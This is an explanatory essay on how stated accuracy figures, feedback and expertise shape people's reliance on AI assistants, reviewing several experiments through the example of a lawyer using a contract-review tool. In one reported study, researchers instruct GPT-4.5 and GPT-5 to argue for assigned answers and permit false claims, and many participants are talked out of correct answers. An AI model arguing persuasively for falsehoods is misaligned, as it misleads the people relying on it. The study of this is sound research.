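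Out of 1,000 clauses, 20 are bad. The tool flags 19 of them, along with 49 of the 980 good ones, so only 19 of its 68 flags (28%) are right. When it clears a clause, it is right 931 times out of 932. A lawyer who assumed that every verdict was 95% likely to be right would trust the flags far too much and the clearances slightly too little.

The share of alarms that are right depends heavily on how common bad clauses are. If 20% of clauses were bad, 83% of the same tool's alarms would be right. A firm that tested it on troublesome contracts could see the 83% and then get the 28% in everyday use. If only 2% of clauses are bad, a useless tool that cleared everything would be 98% accurate, which is higher than the accuracy of the tool that catches nearly all the bad clauses.

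### How large the errors are

A right-or-wrong score counts a notice period that is off by a day and a missed clause that lets the other side cancel the contract as equal errors. *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative* (Perrett, Elliott and colleagues, 2026) instead measures the size of a model's errors. It uses a 2016 competition in which teams of statisticians each wrote a program, without seeing the data, to estimate the effect of a treatment in 7,700 simulated datasets. The organisers knew the true effects because they had generated the outcomes. Perrett and colleagues gave the same instructions to OpenAI's ChatGPT Codex 5.2 and had it write 20 programs independently.

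Three of the programs didn't run. Eight had errors about as large as those of middling human entries, though none matched the best, and their stated margins of error were less trustworthy than those of most experts. Another four ran but did worse, and the last five failed catastrophically. The researchers measure errors in standard deviations of the outcome, where 0.8 counts as a large effect. The typical errors of these five ranged from about 3 to about 219 billion, while the human entries differed from one another by only a few hundredths. The average across the 17 programs that ran is about 19 billion, which is far from every program's result.

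The failures followed a pattern. All eight of the respectable programs used an existing software package for a method called causal forests. The nine others that ran, including all five catastrophic ones, used a different method that the model had programmed from scratch. A statistician who noticed this could have told the model to use the package. The failures would be predictable to her, but not to a manager who couldn't read the code.

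This was one model on one task. The comparison also favours the humans somewhat, because they submitted finished work while the researchers used the model's programs unedited. A user would have noticed the three programs that didn't run, and an error in the billions is also easy to notice. The program with an error of 3 is more worrying because its results could look plausible.

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends that test reports give the frequency of errors, their severity and any recurring failures separately instead of merging them into one score. It also recommends setting the minimum acceptable results before the test begins. A contract-review vendor could report the severity of errors by stating how often the assistant made one that would have changed the advice to the client.

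### When the average is the right estimate

For a clause about which the lawyer knows nothing else, 90% is still the right estimate, and this holds for all three assistants. If someone picks a clause at random from the firm's work, she should give odds of nine to one that the assistant's answer is right, even if the assistant is certain to be right or certain to be wrong on that clause and she cannot tell which. The firm also needs the average for planning, because it implies about 100 wrong answers in every 1,000 questions.

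The condition fails if the clause did not come to her at random. Lawyers ask for help with clauses that puzzle them, which changes the mix of questions, and two sides have already read a disputed clause differently. The condition also fails if she knows the clause belongs to a group with a different error rate, such as amended contracts, or if the answer is an alarm from a tool that looks for a rare problem.

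The average most often fails to describe a single answer because the user has read the clause herself. Suppose she is right 80% of the time, the assistant is right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. If they agree on a yes-or-no question, their shared answer is right 97% of the time. If they disagree, the assistant is right only 69% of the time. If she is a specialist who is right 95% of the time, the assistant is right in just 32% of their disagreements, so she should keep her own answer when they disagree, even though the assistant is right on 90% of questions overall. If they tend to misread the same badly drafted clauses, their shared answers are right less often than these figures suggest.

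## How much a stated figure changes reliance

Knowing how often the assistant is right helps the lawyer only if it affects what she does. To test whether people act on such figures, researchers have told participants different accuracy figures for the same system. Almost all the participants were laypeople, and the systems were simple models that gave yes-or-no answers.

### Speed dates and identical predictions

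The largest of these tests is the speed-dating study by Yin and colleagues. In its main experiment, 1,994 Americans recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, each made 40 predictions about whether someone at a real speed-dating event wanted to see their date again. Participants saw facts such as the two people's ages, what the person valued in a partner and how the person had rated the date. They answered, saw a model's yes-or-no prediction, and could then change their answer.

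One group was told nothing about the model's accuracy. The others read that the model had been correct for 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of the people in a large set of speed daters, and saw the figure again beside every prediction. The figures were true, as the researchers had built four models that scored these percentages on 500 other speed daters but gave identical answers on the 40 cases in the experiment. The researchers randomly assigned the figures to participants, so any systematic difference in reliance came from the figure itself.

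After 20 predictions, participants saw their own score so far and the model's, which was always 80%. They did not learn which predictions had been right.

The study measures the figure's influence with eta squared (η²), the share of the variation between participants that the stated accuracy accounts for. It would be 0 if every group had the same average, and 1 if the groups differed but everyone who heard the same figure behaved identically.

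| | η² before feedback | η² after feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement fraction | 0.036 | 0.007 |
| Switch fraction | 0.061 | 0.014 |
| Trust, on a scale of one to ten | 0.049 | 0.008 |

All six effects are statistically significant, but even the largest explains only about 6% of the variation. The rest comes from other things, such as differences between people. A small η² can still accompany a noticeable shift in the average. If the effect on switching came entirely from a difference between people who heard 90% or 95% and everyone else, the two groups' averages would be about half a standard deviation apart before feedback and a quarter of a standard deviation apart afterwards.

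In a summary of the speed-dating results by He and colleagues, who later ran their own experiment, people who heard no accuracy figure ended up agreeing with the model on about 75% of predictions, and people who heard that it was 90% or 95% accurate agreed on about 80%. The five-point difference understates the change in reliance, because most of the agreement was there before anyone saw the model's answer. People who heard no figure switched to the model's answer in 30% of disagreements. In 100 predictions, they must therefore have agreed with the model on about 64 from the start and switched on 11 of the other 36. To reach 80 agreements from the same starting point, people who heard 90% or 95% would have had to switch on 16 of the 36, or 44%.

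When Yin and colleagues compared the groups in pairs, they found two clusters. People who heard 60%, 70% or no figure behaved similarly, and people who heard 90% or 95% relied on the model more. All but two of the 39 statistically significant differences were between the clusters. These results suggest that a vendor whose product improves from 90% to 95% will see little change in how users behave. They don't prove that people respond only to whether a figure sounds high, because the experiment may have missed smaller differences within each cluster.

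Half the participants could earn an extra 10 cents for each correct prediction, up to $4. This had no detectable effect on reliance, but the bonus was too small to show what a lawyer would do when a mistake could lose her client a contract.

### What changed after feedback

The effect of the stated figure fell by roughly four-fifths once people had seen the scores. He and colleagues' description of feedback as cancelling the effect overstates the result. A smaller effect remained, though it took a larger gap between figures to produce a detectable difference. No two groups still differed significantly in agreement, and most of the remaining differences in switching were between people told 60% and people told 90% or 95%.

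Agreement also rose in all ten groups (the five accuracy conditions, each with and without the bonus), including among people who had heard 95% and then learned that the model had scored 80%. This is probably because their own scores were worse. Only 68 of the 1,994 participants (3.4%) had done as well as the model on the first 20 cases.

Yin and colleagues looked for further evidence of this in 176 participants whose own score was higher than the model's stated accuracy but lower than its observed accuracy. For example, someone told that the model was 60% accurate might have scored 70% and then learned that the model had scored 80%. If these participants had compared themselves with the stated figure, they should have relied on the model less. Instead, they switched more often, by 11 to 23 percentage points, although the increases in the two smallest sets could be due to chance.

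Two further experiments varied the accuracy that people observed.

| Participants | Stated accuracy | Observed accuracy on the first 20 cases | Effect of the stated figure after feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,994 | none, 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% | 80% | much smaller, still significant |
| 757 | 60% or 90% | 55% | none detected |
| 757 (same experiment) | 60% or 90% | 100% | significant |
| 1,042 | 50% or 90% | 55%, 80% or 100% | present at all three levels |

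The two results for an observed accuracy of 55% seem to conflict. In the second experiment, the stated figure made no difference once people had seen the model do badly, but in the third it still did. Yin and colleagues suspect that the gap between stated figures of 60% and 90% was too small for their sample to detect an effect, while the gap between 50% and 90% was large enough. A poor record seems to leave a stated figure with little influence, though not necessarily none.

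Only the third experiment could directly measure the effect of observed accuracy, because everyone saw the same predictions in the second half. People relied more on a model that had performed better, whether its stated accuracy was 50% or 90%.

### A stated 75% on loan decisions

He and colleagues tested a figure between the two clusters. They asked 281 people from Prolific, another site for paid online studies, to accept or reject ten loan applications using 12 facts about each, such as income, credit history and loan size. Participants made a first decision, saw the system's recommendation and then made a final decision. They earned £1.50, plus 10 pence for every correct decision.

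One group saw only the recommendation, and a second group also saw that the system was 75% accurate. A third group saw the 75% figure with an analogy comparing the system's reliability with the punctuality of French trains, a five-day weather forecast or the AstraZeneca Covid vaccine.

| What participants saw | Participants | Final decisions that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 87 | 54% |
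| Recommendation and "75%" | 92 | 55% |
| Recommendation, "75%" and an analogy | 102 | 48% |

The groups did not differ significantly in agreement, switching or stated trust in the system, but the analogy group was significantly less accurate. He et al. suggest that the analogies reminded people that the system could be wrong, which made them trust their own judgement more. This explanation is speculative because the analogy group did not rely on the system significantly less than the others.

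The analogies also had problems. Many participants knew nothing about French trains, and one who thought weather forecasts were usually wrong found it ironic to use one as an example of 75% accuracy. Of the 57 people who criticised their analogy, 14 said the percentage was clear enough without it.

In a second study, 248 people saw all three analogies, each attached to four loan applications. They were far more familiar with the forecasts and the vaccine than with the trains, but they relied on the system about equally with all three. Because everyone saw an analogy, the study could not test whether analogies lower accuracy.

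The main experiment by He and colleagues may have been too small to find a modest effect. Its sample size was chosen to detect an effect equivalent to an η² of about 0.06. In the speed-dating experiment, the effect of stated accuracy on agreement was only 0.036, and most of that came from the people who heard 90% or 95%. The two results are therefore compatible. Neither experiment found that a stated accuracy in the 60s or 70s made people rely on a system more.

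### Six correct predictions or seven

The paper gives conflicting figures for the loan system's accuracy on the ten applications. It lists six correct predictions and four wrong ones when describing how the researchers chose the applications, but reports seven correct predictions in the results section.

The published results fit seven. About 48% of all final decisions were wrong. According to the paper, 49.3% of those errors came from agreeing with a wrong recommendation and 50.7% from rejecting a correct one, which makes 23.7% and 24.3% of all decisions. People must therefore have agreed with the system on

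(system's accuracy − 24.3%) + 23.7%

of the decisions, which is within a point of the system's accuracy. The reported agreement fraction was 69% to 71%, depending on how comfortable people were with numbers. If the system had been right on only six applications, agreement would have been about 59%.

The paper's breakdown also shows both kinds of error on every application. If everyone had seen the same recommendation for a given application, all the wrong decisions on it would have been of one kind. The system's mistakes therefore probably fell on different applications for different participants, although the description of the selection suggests otherwise.

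The gap between 75% and either number hardly matters for the main finding. Participants saw no results as they went along, so they could not have noticed it. Even if they had seen results, the gap would have been hard to detect, because a system that is right 75% of the time will get six or fewer out of ten right about 22% of the time.

The gap matters more for the conclusion that people under-relied on the system. They were right on 52% of their decisions. If the system were right 75% of the time, always following it would have raised their accuracy by 23 points. With seven correct predictions the gain would have been 18 points, and with six only 8.

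The number of correct predictions also affects how well participants appear to have spotted the system's mistakes. If the system was right 70% of the time, participants agreed with about 65% of its correct recommendations and 79% of its wrong ones. If it made six correct predictions, both rates were about 59%. In either case, participants did not follow the system more often when it was right.

People may have agreed more often with the wrong recommendations because the task was hard. In a pilot, 20 people who received no advice were right 43% of the time, which is worse than tossing a coin. When people's first answers are mostly wrong, wrong recommendations will match them more often than correct ones will.

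He and colleagues think that people relied too little on the system because they overestimated their own ability. The experiment can't confirm this because participants weren't asked to estimate their ability. The speed-dating results give some support, since people there relied on the model more after seeing their own scores. If overconfidence is the cause, explaining the 75% more clearly won't help much, because people are comparing it with an inflated estimate of their own ability.

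### How people weight a stated 90%

People may also underweight a high accuracy figure because of how they treat probabilities in general. In earlier work in economics and psychology, people overreacted to unlikely events and underreacted to likely ones. In *Probability Weighting in Interactive Decisions*, Cockburn, Gutwin and colleagues (2022) apply this idea to interfaces that offer suggestions or change a user's input to match what they seem to want. They report evidence that people overuse bad assistance and underuse good assistance.

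Researchers describe this pattern with a weighting curve, which shows how much a stated probability counts when someone makes a decision. One common version is a formula that Tversky and Kahneman developed for gambles:

W(p) = p^g / (p^g + (1 − p)^g)^(1/g)

Here p is the stated probability, W(p) is the weight it receives, and g sets the shape of the curve. When g is 1, the weight equals the stated probability. When g is smaller, the curve is flatter in the middle, so a difference between two middling probabilities affects a decision less than it should.

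If g is 0.75 and the stated accuracy is 90%, p^g is about 0.924 and (1 − p)^g is about 0.178. Their sum is 1.102, which becomes 1.138 when raised to the power 1/0.75. Dividing 0.924 by 1.138 gives 0.81. People with this curve would value a 90% chance of winning £100 at £81, assuming they valued each pound equally.

With the same g, a 10% chance counts for too much and the higher probabilities count for too little.

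| Probability | Weight with g = 0.75 |
|---|---|
| 10% | 16% |
| 50% | 47% |
| 60% | 54% |
| 70% | 62% |
| 90% | 81% |
| 95% | 88% |
| 99% | 96% |

A curve of this shape would fit the weak response to 90% and 95% in the speed-dating experiment, but it doesn't explain the two clusters. The weight rises by 8 points between 60% and 70% and by 7 points between 90% and 95%, so people should have responded to those differences too, unless the response was too small for the experiment to detect.

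A curve like this doesn't necessarily make people rely on a system too little, either. The curve always rises, so 90% still gets more weight than 70%. A lawyer who knew she was right 70% of the time and the assistant 90% would compare weights of 62% and 81% and still choose the assistant's answer. She would choose wrongly only if she discounted the assistant's accuracy and not her own. For example, if she felt 85% sure of her reading, she might keep it over the answer of an assistant whose 90% felt like 81%.

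The curve would have more effect on whether she checks a clause. In the earlier example, where missing an error costs 20 times as much as checking, she should accept an answer once its chance of error falls below 5%. If she weighted the chance of error by the same curve, 5% would count as nearly 10%, and she would keep checking until the assistant was about 98% accurate.

### "Correct" and "incorrect"

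A vendor can describe the same system as correct 80% of the time or incorrect 20% of the time. Both descriptions carry the same information, so if people rely on the system differently after reading one rather than the other, the difference must come from the wording.

The weighting curve predicts a small difference between stating a model's accuracy and stating its error rate. "Correct 80%" receives a weight of 71%, while "incorrect 20%" receives a weight of 25%, which leaves 75% for being right. On this reasoning, a vendor would do slightly better to state the error rate. But the curve depends only on the number, and the word "incorrect" also draws attention to the possibility of a mistake, which could easily make people more cautious and outweigh the four-point difference.

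For the lawyer, the wording could matter more when accuracy is high. "98% accurate" and "wrong on one clause in 50" describe the same assistant, but only the second makes it obvious that the assistant will make one error, on average, in a 50-clause contract. A vendor could give her both figures.

### How often to follow, and when

He et al. say that people who agree with a system only 80% of the time when its accuracy is 90% or 95% rely on it less than its accuracy warrants. This wrongly suggests that someone with a 90% accurate system should follow it about 90% of the time.

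Suppose the lawyer is right 70% of the time and the assistant 90%, and nothing helps her tell which clauses it gets wrong. If she follows it on a random share f of clauses and uses her own reading on the rest, her accuracy is

0.9 × f + 0.7 × (1 − f) = 0.7 + 0.2 × f

Her expected accuracy rises with every extra clause on which she follows the assistant. Following it on 80% of them gives 0.72 + 0.14, or 86%. Following it on 90% gives 88%, and following it on all of them gives 90%. Her accuracy would still rise if the assistant were right only 71% of the time, just above her own 70%, though she would gain much less. She does best to accept all its answers if it is more accurate than she is and none if it is less accurate, rather than matching the share she accepts to its accuracy.

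She can also agree with the assistant without following it. If her errors and the assistant's are independent, they will give the same yes-or-no answer on 66% of clauses before she has seen its reading. If they agree on 80% afterward, she switched to its answer in about 41% of their disagreements, and her accuracy is only 78%.

| How the lawyer uses the assistant | Her accuracy |
|---|---|
| Never follows it | 70% |
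| Agrees with it on 80% of final answers, switching at random | 78% |
| Follows it on a random 80% of clauses | 86% |
| Follows it on a random 90% of clauses | 88% |
| Always follows it | 90% |
| Always picks whichever of the two readings is right | 97% |

The last row is possible only if she knows who is right whenever she and the assistant disagree, and she can't learn that from the figure. If she knows her own accuracy, she can tell from the 90% that following the assistant everywhere is better than ignoring it. She needs information about individual clauses to gain the last seven points.

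*AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) separates the quantity of reliance from its quality. If a system gets seven of ten yes-or-no decisions right, a person who follows it seven times relies on it at a rate that matches its accuracy. That person could get all ten right by rejecting the three wrong recommendations, or only four right by rejecting three correct ones.

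A person who overrides some of a system's yes-or-no answers does better than by always following it only if more than half of the overrides are right. If the lawyer rejects ten of the assistant's answers in a hundred, at least six of them have to be wrong for her to beat 90%. Most participants in the speed-dating experiment would have struggled to override the model correctly that often. Judging by the number whose scores exceeded 70%, roughly nine in ten were right on 70% or less of the first 20 cases, while the model was right on 80%. They would generally have done better to accept all its answers, whichever accuracy figure they had heard.

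Unlike these participants, the lawyer can also check a clause, so accepting every answer is best for her only when the errors she would catch matter less than the time checking would take.

### Anchoring, evidence or under-use

Before feedback, people who heard that the model was 90% accurate had good reason to rely on it more than people who heard 60%, because the figure was their only information about its accuracy. But people who heard 90% or 95% gave the figure too little weight. They kept their own answer in over half of the cases where they disagreed with the model, although most of them were less accurate than it was.

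Participants' behaviour after feedback is a better test of anchoring, because it shows whether they moved away from the stated figure when new evidence arrived. The stated figure's effect on their behaviour fell by about four-fifths. If they had pooled the model's score on the first 20 cases with its score on the 500 speed daters in the test, the gap between their estimates would have narrowed very little. Someone told 90% would have estimated the model's accuracy at 89.6% (466 out of 520), and someone told 60% would have estimated it at 60.8% (316 out of 520).

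This is the opposite of anchoring on the stated figure. Participants might have neglected sample size, as people did in Tversky and Kahneman's hospital question, and given 20 cases as much weight as hundreds. Their response might also have been reasonable. They read only that the test set was "large", and they might have doubted that it resembled the cases in front of them. They had also just learned that the model was better than they were, which was reason enough to follow it more, whatever the stated figure.

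The extreme records suggest the opposite. A model that is right 60% of the time would get 20 out of 20 about once in 27,000 attempts. People who had heard 60% and then saw a perfect score should therefore have concluded that the figure didn't apply to these cases, and relied on the model about as much as people who had heard 90%, but a difference remained. A model that is right 90% of the time would get 11 or fewer out of 20 about once in 17,000 attempts, so a score of 11 should have almost eliminated the difference between people who had heard 50% and people who had heard 90%, but in the third experiment it didn't.

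These results look like mild anchoring. Participants also kept seeing the stated figure after they had reason to discard it, and some may have taken that as a sign that it still applied.

The design of the speed-dating and loan experiments may have created a stronger anchor, because participants in both committed to an answer before they saw the system's. Schoeffer and colleagues warn that people may then anchor on their first guess, and note that many real decisions don't begin with an independent human answer. A lawyer who reads the assistant's "yes" before the clause itself might rely on that answer much more than these participants did, whatever accuracy figure she has heard.

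On the whole, people under-used high figures, largely ignored middling ones, and sometimes held on to a figure slightly longer than they should have. Whether a figure raises or lowers reliance depends on what people would have assumed without it. In the lie-detection experiment *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, people overestimated the weaker advisors and relied on them less after learning their true accuracy. In the speed-dating study, people who heard no figure behaved as if they had heard 60% or 70%, so only the high figures changed their behavior. A lawyer who already assumes that the assistant is nearly always right might rely on it less after hearing 90%.

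### Stated accuracy and language models

None of these experiments stated a language model's accuracy, and the research on language models has mostly tested other kinds of information. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) cites earlier work on decision aids for the finding that accuracy information can increase reliance. The newer experiments it describes vary other features, such as explanations and expressions of uncertainty. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports that most research on reliance has used older kinds of model, such as specialised classifiers, although work on language models is growing.

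These results might not transfer to a contract-review assistant. The speed-dating model answered only yes or no, so the percentage beside its answer was almost the only thing people could judge it by. A contract-review assistant gives reasons in fluent prose, and *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* reports that explanations can increase reliance on language models. A lawyer reading a persuasive paragraph about her clause might pay even less attention to the stated 90%, or she might be unable to judge the paragraph and rely on that figure instead.

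Existing experiments also don't measure how accurate people think the system is after hearing a figure. They record what people do, and sometimes how much they trust the system. Measuring perceived accuracy as well would help to separate anchoring from under-use. Someone who hears 90% and still rejects the system's answers may not believe the figure, or may believe it and think she can do better.

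An experiment registered in August 2026 would measure those beliefs. In *Ambiguous Reliability and the Weight of Advice*, Nguyen (2026) plans to give people a system's accuracy as a range and ask them for their own range, which would show how far they adopt its midpoint and width. Nguyen predicts that a range will make people who dislike ambiguity rely on the system less and people who like ambiguity rely on it more. If so, adding a margin of error to the lawyer's 90% would make the figure more honest, but the effect on her reliance would depend partly on how she feels about ambiguity.

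## Whether feedback and expertise correct the figure's influence

In the speed-dating study, most of the figure's effect faded after the researchers showed participants the model's score. Someone who wants vendors to state an accuracy figure can argue that experience will also correct the lawyer's anchoring. If she has heard 90% and the assistant does worse than that on her contracts, she should learn to expect less after a few mistakes. But nobody shows her a score. She has to find the mistakes herself, and each wrong answer comes with a fluent explanation of why it is right.

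### A track record of four answers

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, ran four experiments on how reliance on a language model changes with use. Participants answered 30 questions with two options each, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and rated their confidence in every answer. One question asked when a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day would be half as big as on day 10. (The answer is day 9, not day 5.)

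They then discussed five of the questions with an assistant, for up to five minutes each, and could change their answers. The assistant was GPT-4.5 in the first three experiments and GPT-5 in the fourth. The researchers instructed it to argue for a particular answer and allowed it to make false claims. In the first four conversations, it argued for the correct answer always, half the time or never, depending on the participant's group. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant. Only some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation.

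The last three columns of the table give the share of people who adopted the assistant's answer in the fifth conversation. The third and fourth rows come from the same experiment.

| Participants | Feedback | Fifth question | After four right answers | After two right and two wrong | After four wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 123 students | yes | one they felt unsure of | 95% | 80% | 61% |
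| 128 students | no | one they felt unsure of | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 106 students | yes | one they had right and felt sure of | 67% | – | 21% |
| 97 students | no | one they had right and felt sure of | 38% | – | 48% |
| 140 Prolific users | yes | one they felt sure of, rightly or wrongly | 90% | 55% | – |

With feedback, people relied much more on an assistant that had been right than on one that had been wrong. Without feedback, they relied about equally on an assistant with a perfect record and one with a very poor record (the difference between 38% and 48% could be due to chance). Participants never saw an accuracy figure, so these experiments show how people correct an impression formed through use, but not whether a stated accuracy of 90% would slow that correction.

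The assistant's last answer in that experiment was always wrong, so the 67% who switched to it after feedback on four right answers gave up a correct answer of their own. Participants had been about 95% sure of these answers on average. Those who switched had good reason to, because the assistant had already disagreed with them twice, and both times the feedback had shown that it was right and they were wrong. They had learned that it was reliable, which was true of the first four answers but didn't help them judge the fifth. Only 38% of those without feedback made the same mistake after the same four right answers. A lawyer who has checked the assistant's work on twenty clauses and found it all correct is in a similar position when it gets the twenty-first wrong.

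Seeing the assistant fail did not fully stop people from following it either. In the first experiment, after watching it fail four times in a row, 61% of participants adopted its answer to a question they felt unsure about. Jones and colleagues calculate that about 40% would have switched by chance. When people felt sure of their answer, the share fell to 21%, which is not significantly above chance for that question.

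Participants mostly learned to trust the model less. In the fourth experiment, 83% accepted GPT-5's answer the first time it disagreed with them, before it had any record. The share was 90% after four right answers, a rise that could be due to chance, and 55% after a mixed record. In an unplanned comparison that kept the proportion of true claims equal, a perfect record raised the share from 74% to 90%. If people start this high, a stated accuracy of 90% has little room to raise their reliance, and they need feedback about mistakes to lower it.

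The fourth experiment also used other participants as advisers. People followed these human advisers less often, and a good record made little difference. 51% adopted the adviser's answer after four right ones, compared with 45% after a mixed record. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may expect software to keep behaving as it has, or that the human advisers explained even correct answers badly. If the first explanation is right, people are giving a language model's record more weight than a person's, even though a model can get the same question right one day and wrong the next.

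### Noticing errors without learning from them

Participants without feedback noticed some of the assistant's mistakes. In the first four conversations of the third experiment, when the assistant disagreed with them, they adopted its answer 81% of the time if it was right and 48% if it was wrong. But in the fifth conversation they were equally ready to follow the assistant whether it had previously argued only for true answers or only for false ones.

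Participants' opinion of the assistant shifted a little. In the second experiment, they rated how often it had said incorrect things on a scale from 1 to 7. The assistant that was always wrong was rated 4.0, and the one that was always right 3.0. A questionnaire about trust would have measured this doubt, but the doubt had no visible effect on how much participants relied on the assistant.

People resisted false answers best when they were confident and correct. Jones and colleagues pooled the conversations in which the assistant's record could not explain the result. They estimate that someone 50% confident in an answer was about as easy to talk into a false answer as into a true one. When the person was 90% confident, the assistant was 17 percentage points more successful arguing for the truth. This is some evidence that expertise helps, since a specialist in assignment clauses will more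 often be both confident and correct. But people tend to consult an assistant about things they don't already know.

A contract-review tool's errors may be easier to catch than these were. GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 were instructed to win the argument, whereas a commercial assistant that misreads a clause has no such instruction. In the third experiment, discussing a wrong answer also led more people to adopt it (42%) than seeing only a one-line recommendation did (17%). The participants were students and online workers with little at stake.

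A user can seek feedback by questioning an answer. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, studied 489,283 exchanges from two collections of real chatbot conversations. When users replied to a checkable claim, they asked for support or disputed it 28.7% of the time. A language model sorted the replies, and a human reviewer agreed with about nine in ten of those it marked as checks or challenges. The transcripts do not show whether the users were right to object, or how many others looked the answer up elsewhere without mentioning it. Asking the assistant whether it is sure is a weak test, because the reply comes from the same system that made the claim.

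### From one answer to the next

Even with good feedback, the lawyer learns only about the clause she checked and has to guess about the next one. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 such guesses from Prolific users. Each participant estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise the estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks in the MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard benchmarks.

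For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not revise their estimate, so the researchers steered the survey towards pairs likely to change people's minds. They then trained BERT, a small and older language model, to predict when people would revise. Its predictions suggest that people revise more often after seeing a wrong answer (46%) than after seeing a right one (32%). If so, a few visible mistakes would change the lawyer's expectations more than the same number of right answers.

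People can also infer too much from a correct answer. In one case, participants who saw Llama 2 correctly calculate an economic quantity became more confident that it could solve a basic arithmetic problem, which it got wrong. In another, it correctly tracked which players had swapped positions in a football team but failed an almost identical problem.

This habit can make a more capable model worse in use. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic, and a second that can also do multivariable calculus but fails at simpler single-variable calculus. The second model is better on any fixed test, but a user who sees it solve an advanced problem may give it all her math questions. If she has 100 questions of each type, she would give the first model only the arithmetic and get all 100 right, but she would give the second model all 300 and get 200 right.

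To see whether this happens with real models, Vafa and colleagues scored eight of them on how well people's expectations matched the questions each model got right. They used BERT's predictions of what people would expect, not live choices. The score can put extra weight on wrong answers. If a wrong answer does α times as much harm as a right one does good, a person should use the model only when

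estimated chance of a right answer ≥ α / (1 + α)

The threshold is 50% when α = 1 and 95% when α = 19. The lawyer who loses 20 times as much by missing an error as by checking a clause also has a threshold of 95%.

| Threshold for using the model | GPT-4 | Alpaca (a much smaller model) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.569 | 0.466 |
| 90% | 0.408 | 0.397 |
| 95% | 0.386 | 0.393 |
| 99% | 0.379 | 0.392 |

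Vafa and colleagues conclude that the largest models can give people false confidence when mistakes are costly. Of the eight models they compared, GPT-4 was the best at the 50% threshold and the worst at 99%, while Alpaca went from worst to best.

The reversal is small, though. At the 99% threshold, the score depends almost entirely on how much people doubt the model on questions it will get wrong. Scores between 0.379 and 0.392 mean that people gave every model a little over a 60% chance of answering those questions correctly, with only one or two percentage points between GPT-4 and Alpaca. The calculation is also based on 500 sampled pairs of questions.

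Developers have since replaced these models, so the ranking is out of date. Vafa and colleagues recommend repeating the survey over time because people may come to understand language models better. The mechanism could still affect the lawyer. If the assistant explains a difficult indemnity clause perfectly, she may stop checking its reading of notice periods, even though language models still fail on some questions that people find easy. When she hears a headline accuracy figure, she makes the same kind of inference from a larger set of successes.

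### When the figure no longer fits the cases

A stated figure can be especially harmful if the user still believes it after her work has moved away from the test material. *To Err Is AI!* (He, Bharos and Gadiraju, 2024) starts from this problem. (Gadiraju and He also worked on the loan experiment.) The study tested whether practice at finding a system's errors helps people rely on it appropriately, but not whether users notice when the material changes. Its 234 lay participants saw no accuracy figure, and the data stayed the same throughout.

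Participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with help from a system that was right on eight of the ten reviews in each of two rounds. Between the rounds, 177 of them tried to spot the system's mistakes on eight practice reviews and learned after each one whether the system had been right. It was right on four of the eight.

The practice did not help these participants, whose average accuracy fell from 67% in the first round to 63% in the second. Their switch fraction fell from 34% to 28%, although the overall changes in reliance were not statistically significant. It fell further, from 39% to 29%, among people who saw the system's wrong answers at the start of the practice. The practice cases may have misled people, because the system was wrong on half of them but on only a fifth of the reviews in the main rounds.

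Over the two rounds, participants thought the system had been right on about 5.8 reviews out of ten, when it had been right on eight. Their estimates of their own performance were much closer: they guessed that about 6.5 of their final answers were correct, and the average was 6.4. He and colleagues partly blame under-reliance on people's inflated view of their own ability. These averages suggest that underestimating the system mattered more, and a truthful "80%" would have addressed that directly.

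*Misplaced Trust*, a 2020 experiment by Suresh and colleagues, comes closer to testing whether people notice when a stated accuracy doesn't match the answers they receive. The researchers asked 175 adults to tell similar animals apart, such as leopards and jaguars, and to judge which of two photographs showed the larger crowd. Short videos gave the image-recognition system's accuracy on each type of question, from 72% to 93%. These figures were correct for the test images, but the researchers chose the questions so that half of the system's recommendations were wrong.

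Participants kept following the recommendations. Their answers matched 84% of those they saw on animals and 78% on crowds, compared with about 50% when the recommendations were hidden. Agreement did not vary with the stated accuracy, so participants showed no sign of responding to the figure or of realising that it was much too high for the questions they were answering.

They had little chance to find out, though. Nobody told them which recommendations were wrong, and they saw only four questions of each type, two of them with wrong recommendations. Even someone who spotted both errors would have had weak evidence against the figure, because a system that is right 80% of the time will make at least two errors on four questions about 18% of the time.

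### How practitioners read benchmark scores

Professionals might need less correction if they discounted the figure from the start. In September 2024, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues interviewed 19 people for *More than Marketing?* (2024). All had either used benchmarks in their work or decided against using them. Eight worked in research, eight on products and three in policy. Koyejo, who distinguishes between a compass and a certificate, co-wrote the paper.

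All three groups used scores to compare models, and a low score was more likely to rule a model out than a high score was to get it approved. The groups treated improvements differently. For the researchers, beating the previous best score was often sufficient, and one said that an academic paper that didn't do so would not get published.

The product and policy practitioners wanted to know whether a model was good enough, which a comparison can't establish. One research scientist working on products said he got "very nervous" when colleagues treated a benchmark result as grounds for a launch. Another participant had never seen anyone base a launch decision on a benchmark. A policy researcher said that governments need to know a model's absolute capabilities. An engineer compared a benchmark score to body weight, which is useful for tracking one person from week to week but not for judging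 which of two people is healthier.

Practitioners usually responded by testing models themselves. Some built private benchmarks from their own use cases, and one company did all its checks by hand because the improvements it cared about were too subtle for automatic scoring to detect. An interviewee building medical benchmarks had found that multiple-choice results did not reflect how models performed in clinical settings.

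These interviews are good evidence that people who work with benchmarks distrust them as proof of what a model can do, but weaker evidence about the lawyer. Most of the participants build, study or evaluate AI systems, and the only practising clinician was a nurse. Hardy and colleagues found participants through professional networks and social media, so people with strong opinions about benchmarks may have been more likely to take part. They also recorded only what people said about scores, and someone who calls benchmarks unreliable may still accept a model's answer at the end of a working day.

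Hardy and colleagues also cite a study of five AI tools in an American hospital. The tools' accuracy, measured against experts' labels, had created expectations that none of them met. This gap became clear only once the hospital was using the tools.

### Whether expertise protects against wrong advice

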